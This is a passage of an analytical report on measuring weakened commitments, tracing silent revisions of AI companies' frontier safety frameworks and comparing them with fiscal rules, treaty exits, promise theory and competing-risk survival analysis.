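1. must, will, commit to, or a present-tense description of practice
2. intend to, aim to, expect to
3. may, could, consider
4. recommend, encourage

A sentence saying that a company "may" do something counts as a commitment, even though it promises very little, so that an assessor can record a move from "will" to "may" as a weakening instead of losing track of the commitment. A move from "must" to "will" counts as no change. International lawyers might object, given the argument over "will" in the Paris Agreement, but company policies do not follow treaty drafting conventions.

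### Finding what happened to each one

The assessor then looks in the new version for the passage on the same subject, which the company may have renumbered, moved or reworded. A commitment counts as retained if the new passage requires the same thing, strengthened if it requires more, and weakened if it requires less. If the commitment now appears only in a companion document or a list of recommendations, it counts as relocated. If it appears nowhere, it counts as removed. Finally, the assessor records as added any commitment in the new version that has no counterpart in the old one.

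Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy removed some commitments and relocated others. According to Zhu, Anthropic removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also took its plans for security audits out of the policy, but similar, less detailed wording appears in a separate compliance document. Anthropic's account of the rewrite did not connect the removed audit plans to that document.

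A change in wording is material if it alters at least one of six things. All the examples below come from Zhu's coding except the one about risk reports, which is from Anthropic's version 3.4.

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Meta stopped covering models that only match the frontier |
| Threshold or trigger | xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonest answers in a test with a qualitative standard |
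| Actor | xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards |
| Strength of obligation | Google DeepMind's safety cases went from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Scope of disclosure | Anthropic guaranteed fewer staff access to unredacted risk reports |
| Consequence | Meta's response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

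Deleting an item from a list is material if the list guaranteed that the company would cover that item. Dropping manipulation from a promise to test for "risks including biology, hacking and manipulation" is material, but it would not be if the list began with "for example".

Some changes strengthen a commitment in one respect and weaken it in another. Zhu records them as weakened and flags them as mixed. Meta's change to its release rule is an example, because the new version also requires evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack.

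### A threshold without its number

Google DeepMind's framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model crossed one of the research thresholds if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, published that September as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), requires that it "has been used" to speed up development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

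Zhu codes this as a weakened threshold because DeepMind removed the number. The number gave "substantially" a meaning, although a defender of the change could point out that it followed "e.g." and that the rule on lists would let a company drop an illustration. It would have been hard to deny under the old text that doubled progress crossed the threshold, but DeepMind could now at least argue the point.

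The new baseline is also less precise, but not necessarily weaker. Suppose AI progress ran at 3 units a year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 5 in 2025 and 6 in 2026. Progress in 2026 would be double the old baseline but only 20% faster than the previous year. However, if "historical" also includes the slower years before 2020, the threshold becomes easier to cross.

The deletion of "can" is the clearest weakening, although Zhu mentions only the missing number in the note on the change. A model crossed the version 2.0 threshold once it was able to produce the acceleration, whereas under version 3.0 someone must already have used it to do so. DeepMind may still act earlier, because its framework also sets alert thresholds that should warn it before a model reaches a critical level.

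Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. They did not mention that one definition no longer included a number. The framework's own section on past changes lists only the dates of earlier versions. Flynn and colleagues did clearly explain that DeepMind had strengthened the framework by adding reviews of safety cases before large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities.

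### A footnote missing from the changelog

According to Zhu, a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework covers models that OpenAI has distilled (trained to imitate another model), fine-tuned (trained further on selected data) or quantised (compressed by storing the weights less precisely). If the original model is below the High threshold, a model derived from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

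Zhu codes the footnote as a weakening, which makes sense because it exempts some models from a process that would otherwise apply to them. An assessor could easily mistake it for an added commitment because the text is new. The exemption is reasonable for quantised models, since compression rarely adds abilities. It is harder to defend for fine-tuned models, because a model that scores just below High in biology could cross the threshold after further training on virology papers. The word "ordinarily" allows OpenAI to make an exception but does not require it to check whether one is needed.

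None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog for this revision mentions the footnote, though item 11 discloses another weakening, the clause on lowering safeguards to follow a rival. The changelog also omits a change to outside access. In 2023 OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, but only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains.

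### Calculating the silent revision rate

For each material change, the assessor considers only what a reader would learn from the company's own account. A change is announced if the reader would know that this commitment had become weaker or stronger, even if the account covers it as part of a group. It is partly announced if the account identifies the subject but not the direction or substance. Microsoft, for example, changed from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve. Its changelog described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which does not show whether reviews had become more or less frequent.

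A change is silent if the company published an account that does not identify it even by subject. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Zhu counted 42 material changes in OpenAI's 2025 revision. OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. For the partly announced changes, a reader would know where to look but not what to expect. The unannounced rate is 57% ((10 + 14) / 42) under the strict count, which includes the partly announced changes, and 24% (10 / 42) under the lenient count, which leaves them out.

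The rate also depends on how finely the assessor divides the text. If one sentence promises to test for three risks and the company drops all three without saying so, the assessor could count one silent change or three. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate across all companies fell from 64% to 49%. Anyone comparing two companies should divide both texts the same way.

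### What the twelve comparisons found

In eight of the twelve pairs, the company published an account of the revision. The last column of this table shows the share of material changes, excluding added commitments, that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Weakened, removed or relocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
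| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI 2023 to 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Together these revisions contain 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of any revision. Its rate is therefore undefined, and the totals exclude the company that disclosed least. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

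The total also leaves out Anthropic's version 2.1, which dropped the promise to define the next safety level's tests, because Zhu did not trace that revision. It excludes revisions for which Anthropic published a redline as well, since a redline marks every edit, though not which edits matter. Zhu traced one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and the redline showed all five material changes. A reader with only Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed two of the five on the strict reading.

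Longer accounts weren't much better at disclosing changes than short ones. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about 14,000 words long and explained in detail why the company had dropped its promise to pause, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced on the strict reading. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates of unannounced changes, although eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

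Across all twelve pairs, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of them weakened, removed or relocated one. That figure excludes 173 added commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it does not mean that three-quarters of all changes made the frameworks weaker. If the additions are included, the share falls to about 48%. Added commitments can be weak too, though, since a new sentence beginning "we may" counts as one.

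The rule for mixed changes also raises the 75% figure. Leaving out the 54 mixed changes lowers it to 70%, and counting them all as strengthenings would still leave it at about 58%. So when these companies changed an existing commitment, they usually weakened it.

### Are weakenings harder to see?

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in all but one of the eight revisions, Anthropic's from version 1.0 to 2.0. Zhu suggests that companies describe what they add more readily than what they loosen, but doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be prouder of what they added.

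On the lenient reading, companies were silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger gap on the strict reading therefore comes from partial announcements. Companies mentioned the subject of the change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but for weakenings they were less likely to make clear which way the commitment had moved.

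The strict gap is also less certain than its statistical test suggests. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if direction made no difference. But the test assumes that every change is independent, while changes in the same revision share a changelog and its authors. Some comparisons within revisions also involve very small numbers. OpenAI's compares only two strengthenings with 30 weakenings.

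### How reliable the coding is

Zhu, the study's only author, was also the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model produced the first set of codes from a written codebook, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows one by one. The rest were accepted after a check of 45 rows led to one correction. The same model then recoded all the commitments three times, and Zhu re-examined every row where any of those runs disagreed with the existing code.

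Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured their agreement with the study's codes using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and 0.92 on whether it weakened or strengthened a commitment. It was only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

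Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The finding that weakenings are harder to see depends on that distinction, so it is the least certain of the main results. The finding that most changes to existing commitments are weakenings is much more certain.

The lenient rate also changed a lot during the study. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, because many changes were recoded from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Readers can put more weight on the strict rate, but it counts vague announcements as silence.

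Agreement between similar models shows that they apply the codebook consistently, but not that the codebook is right. All the coders were Anthropic models, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's revisions. Anthropic's rates are not unusually low, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but it would be worth having people or another company's models repeat the coding. Zhu has published the texts and codes, which makes that possible.

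### An earlier comparison

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could see how the changes affected the scores.

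In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils responsible for oversight, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also introduced the provision on risk relative to competitors.

Stelling and colleagues' tables of these revisions list only changes that lowered scores. Zhu coded the same texts commitment by commitment and found 17 weakenings, 7 strengthenings and 8 additions in DeepMind's revision, and 17 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 7 additions in xAI's. Both studies found that the two companies weakened more existing commitments than they strengthened. These findings are not fully independent, because Zhu took some of the examples that guided the coding from the earlier study, including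 DeepMind's missing "2x".

Stelling and colleagues also question the timing of xAI's change. The company's February draft set specific capability thresholds, and the August version removed them. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to the monitoring site AI Lab Watch. Because the February text was a draft, exceeding its thresholds did not clearly break any rule. But removing a threshold a month after releasing a model that exceeded it deserves the same suspicion as raising a deficit limit after a bad forecast.

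### Weaker wording and weaker practice

This coding doesn't measure what companies do. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public document, or replace a promise that turned out to be badly designed. Detailed promises can also create legal liability, especially now that laws in California and the European Union refer to these documents. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise less, even if its staff keep working exactly as before.

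A company can also keep strong wording and fail to follow it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and risks), even though the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

To find out whether practice changed, an assessor has to compare what the company did before and after the revision. The reports that companies publish with new models are a good place to start, because they often show when the company ran its tests, which risks it covered and whether outsiders took part. If a company replaces "every three months" with "regularly" and its reports still show tests every three months two years later, its practice has not weakened, but it could now test less often without breaching its framework.

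## Deciding whether weakening before a breach counts as noncompliance

After coding a commitment as weaker, an assessor still has to decide what to enter in the promisor's record. In the opening example, the government expected a 4% deficit, raised its limit from 3% to 4.5% in October and finished the year within the new limit. One assessor might record a kept commitment, because the government did what the wording in force required. Another might record a failure, because the government did not do what it had originally promised. A third might use neither label and record that the government weakened the commitment before it could break it.

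### Counting only breaches

The simplest answer is that a valid amendment is not noncompliance. The obligation is whatever the current text requires, and that text, or the law behind it, provides the means of changing it. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations*, a blog post about Helfer's 2005 study of treaty exits, supports this view by comparing treaties with contracts. Contract lawyers study how a party can lawfully end a contract early and accept that doing so can be good for the economy. The post argues that treaty lawyers should do the same, and playfully suggests adding "except on exit" to the old maxim that agreements must be kept.

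Human rights treaties provide some evidence for this view. Several let a government suspend certain rights in an emergency if it notifies the other parties. Helfer describes a study of emergencies from 1976 to 2007, which found that the governments most likely to use this power were stable democracies whose courts and voters could hold them to account. They generally specified which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments without such checks had little need for a legal excuse, and when they formally suspended rights, they usually gave no details and continued the suspension for years. If an assessor counted every suspension as a failure, a government that used the lawful procedure could have a worse record than one that ignored the treaty.

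Suspension is temporary and amendment may not be, so the evidence on suspension applies only partly to amendment. A bigger difficulty is that some promisors control the amendment procedure themselves. Suppose a legislature can raise the deficit limit without anyone else's consent and does so every October, to 4.5%, then 5.5%, then 7%, while the deficit rises from 4% to 5% to 6.5%. An assessor who counts only breaches would find noncompliance only if the limit were raised too late. That assessor would record three kept commitments here, although the last deficit is more than double the original limit.

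### Counting it as noncompliance

The opposite answer starts from the idea that a promisor can't release itself. In Thomas Hobbes' *Leviathan* (1651), a person gets out of a covenant either by performing it or by being forgiven. The promisee forgives by giving back the right that the promise had transferred. A government that raises its own limit has neither performed nor been forgiven.

Many modern philosophers agree with Hobbes on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out T. M. Scanlon's principle. If A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants the assurance, and both understand what is going on, then A must do it unless B consents otherwise or A has some special justification. H. L. A. Hart thought a promise gives the promisee temporary authority over what the promisor does in that matter. David Owens argues that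 people want this authority for its own sake, even when they don't need it to make plans. On any of these accounts, a promisor who rewrites the promise alone makes a decision that belongs to the promisee.

It is hard to say who that someone is when a legislature passes a budget law or a company publishes a policy. Hobbes discussed a similar case in a later chapter, *Of Civil Laws*, where he argued that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not subject to them, because "he that can bind, can release", and a person bound only to himself is not bound. On this reasoning, a policy that its maker can release itself from never created an obligation, so an assessor should remove it from the list of commitments instead of marking it as broken. One of Anthropic's critics came close to the same conclusion about its promise to pause.

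Philosophers have tried to defend promises to oneself against this argument. Alida Liberman, for example, holds that a person cannot revoke some of them, such as vows. But a published policy doesn't need this defense, because it has an audience. Hobbes thought that a bare promise of a future gift does not bind, but he made an exception for someone who offers a prize for a race, because a person who doesn't want others to rely on his words should not let them run. People who took a job at Anthropic because of its promise to pause had similarly already acted in reliance on that promise.

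What people can complain about depends on the theory of promising. On Scanlon's account, they have a complaint if the company led them to expect a pause. Judith Jarvis Thomson requires that the promisee lost something by relying on the promise, which would cover someone who turned down another job but not someone who merely read the policy. On both accounts, the policy's wording is only part of the evidence. A warning that the policy may change lowers what readers can reasonably expect, but staff raise those expectations again if they tell people that the company is bound by it.

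This answer also works poorly for ordinary corrections. If every weakening without the promisees' consent is a failure, a company can never weaken a bad public promise without failing, because the public cannot meet and agree to release it. Treaties raise the reverse problem. The other parties accepted the amendment or exit clause when they joined, so a state that uses it is arguably acting within the promise it made.

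### Can a promisor fail before the due date?

Anyone who counts only breaches can also argue that nothing was due when the wording changed, because the government could not have exceeded an annual limit by October. The Queen's Bench, an English court, dealt with a similar argument in *Hochster v De La Tour* (1853). It recognised what lawyers now call anticipatory repudiation, in which a party's announcement before the due date that it will not perform a contract can itself be a breach.

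In April 1852 Edgar De La Tour hired Albert Hochster as a courier for a three-month tour of Europe, starting on 1 June, at £10 a month. On 11 May De La Tour wrote that he had changed his mind, and he refused to pay compensation. Hochster sued on 22 May. De La Tour's lawyers argued that he could not break the contract before 1 June, and that until then his letter was only an offer to cancel, which he could take back.

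The court decided for Hochster. It noted that a man who promised to marry one woman and then married another was liable at once, even before the date set for the first wedding. It reasoned that a contract for a future date creates a relationship in the meantime, and each side implicitly promises not to do anything inconsistent with it. The court also argued that if Hochster had to wait until June to sue, he would have to turn down other work and equip himself for a tour he knew would not happen. Letting him sue immediately freed him to look for another job, which also reduced what De La Tour owed him. He could instead have chosen to wait and sue after the due date.

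So a promisor can fail before performance is due, at least in contract law. But the court was dealing with someone who "wrongfully renounces" a contract, and the terms it described gave De La Tour no right to cancel. If either side could have cancelled on two weeks' notice, his letter would have ended the contract lawfully on 25 May. A government that raises its limit by the correct procedure likewise acts within the terms of its commitment. The court also required more than "a passing intention" that the promisor might later abandon, so neither a bad forecast nor a minister's complaint that the limit is too strict is a repudiation.

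The ruling is more useful for the time before a lawful change takes effect. According to its own minister, Canada had decided five years before leaving the Kyoto Protocol not to implement it. Under the reasoning in *Hochster*, that looks like repudiation long before Canada gave notice, although a treaty is not an English contract and much would depend on how final the earlier statements were. An assessor should look for such announcements and date them. If a company says in March that it will stop following its policy and amends the policy in June, the amendment does not cover the March statement.

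### Recording a separate outcome

An assessor can also report weakening as a separate result, alongside kept and broken. In the deficit example, the government complied with the wording in force but abandoned the 3% limit. If the assessor records the commitment as kept, readers won't see that the government abandoned the limit, and if the assessor records it as broken, they won't see that the government changed the rule in public instead of ignoring it.

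Counting weakened commitments separately from broken ones is the best default, but the category needs clear limits because promisors will prefer "weakened" to "broken". A commitment is still broken if its text forbade the weaker wording, if the promisor had already failed to do what the old wording required, or if the change took effect too late. If the promisee freely agreed to the change, the promisor was released and did not fail that promisee. "Weakened" should cover only cases where promisors lawfully lowered their own obligation without fresh consent from the people they owed it to.

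### Would this discourage precise promises?

The most serious objection to any record that counts amendments against the promisor is that such a record rewards vague promises, which never need amending, and discourages promisors from fixing mistakes they find in their own rules.

There is some evidence of this effect at Anthropic. After working under the old policy, Karnofsky wanted the company to make fewer commitments whose consequences it did not fully understand. The new policy makes outside review mandatory only at a very high level of capability, partly because an earlier commitment could have bound the company when no suitable reviewer was available. Counting changes as breaches could also penalise useful corrections, such as Congress's 1990 replacement of its deficit limits, which was arguably an improvement.

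These are good reasons not to treat amendment as breach, but they are much weaker as objections to recording weakenings in a separate entry with the promisor's explanation. A correction that leaves the obligation as strong as before isn't a weakening, so it would not appear in that entry. A promisor that knows its promise depends on a condition can also state the condition in the text from the start. One of Anthropic's critics argued that if the promise to pause had depended on other companies adopting similar policies, the policy could have said so. That promise would have been less impressive, but people could have planned around it.

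If weakening a promise carried no penalty, people would have little reason to believe a precise promise, and the promisor would gain little by making one. Rosendorff and Milner's trade model leads to the same conclusion about an escape clause when the penalty for using it is too small.

Some companies would still be deterred from making commitments, and some of that deterrence would be harmful. A more cautious company might never have adopted Anthropic's old policy, and would then have missed the safety work it prompted. Readers may also treat "weakened" as a polite word for "broken", though the assessor can reduce that risk by publishing the circumstances of the change next to the label.

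### Five questions about the circumstances

The most important question is who consented. Fresh consent from the promisee ends the obligation to that promisee, unless it was obtained by force or deception. Consent given in advance, through an exit clause, counts for less, because the other parties agreed only that members could leave, not that this one should leave now. A promisee can release a promisor even when someone else would bear the loss. In Hobbes' example, a servant disobeys his master's order to give money to a stranger. The servant wrongs the master, whom he owed obedience, but the stranger goes without the money.

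The assessor should then ask how much notice the promisor gave, counting from the day affected people could have learned of the change to the day it applied. De La Tour gave Hochster three weeks, and Hochster found an equally good job that started about a month later than the first one would have. People who have invested more need more notice. Helfer mentions investment treaties that protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends.

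The timing test already used for fiscal rules is how close the old rule was to binding when it was changed. An early change looks less like avoidance and usually gives people more time to adjust, but the promisor loses the chance to find that it could have complied after all. Karnofsky considered whether Anthropic should have waited until the last moment in case the stronger safeguards worked out, but said he regarded the change as urgent.

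The next factor is what the promisor gave in return. Hobbes held that if a covenant becomes impossible to perform, the promisor still owes its value or, failing that, a sincere effort to do as much as possible. By that standard, compensation should go to the people who lost by the change and be worth roughly what they lost. New reporting duties may be valuable, but they do not replace a pause for someone who was counting on one.

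Last, the assessor should look at the reason for the change, including whether the promisor knew about the problem when making the commitment. Hobbes thought that a fear could not excuse someone from a covenant if it already existed when he made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Joseph Raz's view that a promise gives the promisor a reason to disregard most of the ordinary reasons for not keeping it. Cost is the most ordinary of these, so a rise in cost is usually a weak explanation for weakening a commitment.

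A government can sometimes offer a good reason instead of compensation, but only if an outsider can test that reason. According to Helfer, compensation under GATT's old escape clause became rare, and governments instead had to show that particular conditions existed at home. Other members could challenge those claims, as they did when the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002.

### The questions applied to six cases

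| Case | Who consented | Notice | How near the old rule was to binding | Given in return | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada leaves Kyoto | Other parties, in advance, through the exit clause | One year | Exit took effect 16 days before the period closed, with emissions far above target | No compensation | Cost of about $14 billion |
| EU steel duty | No agreement required; partners may retaliate | Talks under way by April 2026, duty from July | Immediately, once the old safeguard expired | Quota shares, still under negotiation | Global overcapacity |
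| EU car limits | The EU, to which carmakers owed the limit | None for 2025, which was already under way | Within months | Same average required over three years | Flexibility for the industry |
| US deficit limits, 1987 | Congress and the president | Two days before the fiscal year | Forecast $45.4 billion over the limit | Automatic cuts restored, some savings | Court ruling, which did not explain the higher limit |
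| Anthropic's promise to pause | The board, after consulting the trust | No notice period | Possibly within two years | Risk Reports and a roadmap | Design flaws, and little benefit from pausing alone |
| xAI's thresholds | No outside consent | No published account of the change | Already exceeded, according to AI Lab Watch | Some stronger commitments elsewhere | None published |

The answers to these questions conflict most clearly for Canada and Anthropic. Canada gave a year's notice and used a procedure that the other parties had accepted, but it left when a breach was almost certain and paid nothing. Anthropic changed its promise perhaps two years before it would have had to act on it, and explained the change at length, but nobody outside the company could block it. If an assessor gave a point for each good answer, the two could easily get similar scores for opposite reasons.

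Some of Anthropic's reasons are also stronger than others. The company already knew in 2023 that rivals might carry on while it paused, since the first version of its policy had an escape clause for an extreme case of this. The pressure on staff to find that models were below the thresholds is a stronger reason, because the company could fully appreciate it only after using the policy. Canada's explanation is weaker than either, since its bill was large at least partly because its government had decided not to implement the Protocol.

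The promisee agreed to the change in the EU's car limits, but the change hurt two groups that could not refuse it. Companies that had already spent money to meet the 2025 limit lost some of their advantage over competitors that had not, and people who wanted lower emissions sooner lost the annual check.

Congress had a better claim in 1987 to release itself from its commitment than Anthropic did later. Some philosophers hold that a promisor can accept a promise on behalf of someone it is already responsible for, as a parent does for a young child. If a promisor can also release itself from a promise on that person's behalf, a legislature can at least argue that it represents the voters whom the limit protected. Those voters can also vote its members out. A company has no similar standing to release itself on the public's behalf.

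An assessor should therefore take the questions in order instead of adding up the answers. If the promisee freely consented, the change is not noncompliance between those two parties. If not, how close the promisor was to the old limit when it made the change helps to distinguish avoidance from routine revision. Notice, compensation and reasons then show how the promisor treated the people who had relied on the commitment.

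Under this approach, Canada and the 1987 Congress are both recorded as having weakened a commitment so as not to breach it. Anthropic gets the same entry, with a note that the forecast gave only a reasonable probability that the promise would bind. The EU gets an entry for weakening its annual car limits, but the carmakers it released do not get one. The entry for the EU's steel duty stays open until the talks end.

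xAI is the hardest to place, because its model had reportedly exceeded the thresholds before the company removed them. Since those thresholds were only in a draft, the fairest entry is a weakening, with a note that the change came after the model's release.

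## Calculating the rate of kept commitments

After recording each commitment as kept, broken or weakened, an assessor usually calculates the share that the promisor kept. This share depends on how the calculation treats weakened commitments, so a change of rule can reverse the ranking of two sets of commitments even when the records stay the same.

### Three rules for the same records

Suppose an assessor has followed 20 precise commitments and 20 vague ones for several years. These numbers are invented.

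| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 10 | 12 |
| Broken | 2 | 4 |
| Weakened before a breach | 5 | 1 |
| Never tested | 3 | 3 |

A commitment is never tested if the situation it covers doesn't arise. For example, a company may promise certain protections for models above a capability threshold that none of its models reaches. All three rules leave these commitments out, because the promisor had no chance to keep or break them. If K is the number kept, B the number broken and W the number weakened, the rules are:

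- Drop weakened commitments: K / (K + B)
- Count them as kept: (K + W) / (K + B + W)
- Count them as broken: K / (K + B + W)

| Rule for weakened commitments | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 10/12 = 83% | 12/16 = 75% |
| Counted as kept | 15/17 = 88% | 13/17 = 76% |
| Counted as broken | 10/17 = 59% | 12/17 = 71% |

The promisor's rate of kept commitments is higher for precise commitments under the first two rules and for vague ones under the third, because it weakened five precise commitments and only one vague one. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is always W / (K + B + W), which is 29 percentage points for the precise commitments and 6 for the vague ones. If the assessor gives half credit for each weakened commitment, both groups score 12.5 out of 17, or 74%.

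Dropping the weakened commitments produces the same rate as assuming that the promisor would have kept 83% of them, about four of the five. That assumption is optimistic if the promisor weakened them because it expected to break them. If the promisor kept to the new wording, counting them as kept measures how often it obeyed the wording in force. Counting them as broken measures how many of the original promises it fulfilled.

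These groups are also small, so an assessor shouldn't make much of the eight-point gap between them. If the promisor had broken one more of its precise commitments instead of keeping it, the first rule would give 9/12, or 75%, the same as for the vague ones.

### Counting over time

These rates treat a promise that lasted ten years the same as one that lasted ten months. To account for time, an assessor could use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go before an event such as death or a relapse. But the standard method gives misleading results if the assessor treats a weakened commitment as one that merely stopped being tracked.

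Suppose a promisor makes 10 commitments on the same day. In each of the next two years, it breaks one and then weakens two.

| Year | Unchanged and unbroken at the start | Broken | Then weakened | Left as first written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The standard method, known as Kaplan–Meier, takes the commitments still under observation in each period, works out the share that escaped a breach, and multiplies the shares together. Researchers "censor" a patient who leaves the study, which means they use what they know up to that point and nothing afterwards. If the assessor censors the weakened commitments, the result is:

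9/10 × 6/7 = 77%

Yet only four of the ten commitments, or 40%, survive as first written.

The 77% is hypothetical because the calculation treats the two commitments weakened in the first year as if they had stayed in force and faced the same one-in-seven risk of breach in the second year as the others. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that researchers have interpreted such figures as the probability of an event in an "ideal world" where the other types of event do not exist, which here would be a world without amendments. The assumption of equal risk is doubtful because promisors have most reason to weaken the commitments they are about to break.

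Statisticians call events like these competing risks. In *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) explain that a competing event either prevents the event under study or changes its probability. For example, researchers may want to know how many breast cancer patients later develop ovarian cancer. A patient who dies first cannot develop it, and a patient who has her ovaries removed as a precaution is much less likely to. Amendment is more like the surgery than the death, because a promisor can choose it to avoid a breach.

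Satagopan and colleagues also illustrate the problem with a study of how many patients with Fanconi anaemia, a rare inherited disorder, developed blood cancer. One patient was alive without it at 509 months, and another died without it at 522 months. The standard method censors both in the same way, although only the first could still develop the cancer.

Their solution has two steps. The assessor first works out what share of commitments entered each period neither broken nor weakened, and then multiplies that share by the risk of breach during the period:

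- Year 1: 100% × 1/10 = 10%
- Year 2: 70% × 1/7 = 10%

Adding these gives a 20% chance of breach within two years. The same procedure gives a 40% chance of weakening, which leaves a 40% chance that a commitment survives as first written. The standard method would have put the chance of breach at 23%, which is close, so the main danger is that readers will take the remaining 77% as the share of promises that held.

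If the promisor had weakened the two broken commitments just in time, the standard method would give 100% instead of 77%, but the share of commitments surviving as first written would still be 40%. A promisor can therefore improve its apparent record by getting better at amending its commitments, without keeping any more of its original promises.

The promisor might have kept some of the four weakened commitments if it had not changed them. Without the changes, it would have kept between 40% of its original commitments (if it broke all four) and 80% (if it kept all four). Forecasts made at the time of each change can narrow that range.

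To catch breaches of an amended commitment, the assessor should give the new wording its own entry, with its own starting date and a link to the original. But counting these entries in the same rate as the originals would give a promisor that amends every year an extra kept commitment each time.

### How long safety frameworks keep their wording

Zhu's study of AI safety frameworks allows a similar calculation for real commitments. xAI's five versions, from February 2025 to June 2026, give four revisions to follow. They weakened, removed or relocated 1 of 42 commitments, then 17 of 42, then 1 of 43, and finally 24 of 48. The share that came through all four without weakening is roughly:

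41/42 × 25/42 × 42/43 × 24/48 = 28%

This assumes that xAI weakened the commitments it added later as readily as the older ones. The earliest versions were also drafts, and the figure covers only xAI's wording, not its conduct.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed more in one step. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the old version and found that 56 became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere; 4 became stronger; and 9 (13%) stayed the same. At Microsoft, 27 of 40 (68%) stayed the same. Scores for Anthropic from 2025 and late 2026 would therefore measure largely different promises, even if both were accurate.

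Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and score the company again after each revision. Rescoring keeps the score current, but it also lets a company raise its score by lowering its standards. The assessor should therefore continue to report results against the original text.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the commitments, so a company couldn't improve its score by rewriting its own policy.

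But the wording changed between rounds of signing. The commitments signed by seven companies in July 2023 covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, while those signed by other companies in September covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. Under the July wording, a company that lagged behind the frontier might have had no model that the commitments covered. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, partly because the September text focused on the company's most advanced model and the July text had named several flagships. Scoring this way makes the results comparable, but it may hold some companies to more than they originally promised.

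A company received a point if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator, and zero if they did not. A zero could mean that the company had broken the commitment, or that it had kept it and published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A record of kept commitments should list such a zero as "not shown", as with OpenAI's rule on halting development.

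Untested commitments could count in a company's favour. Several indicators concerned watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images, and companies that made no such models met them automatically. The average score for that commitment was 92% across all 16 companies, but 84% among the eight that made such models. In the invented example, if the assessor counted the three untested commitments in each group as kept and dropped the weakened ones, the rates would rise from 83% to 87% for the precise group and from 75% to 79% for the vague one.

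Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 (76%) before discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. Assessors can reasonably disagree about whether a promisor kept a vague commitment, so rates for vague commitments are less certain than rates for precise ones.

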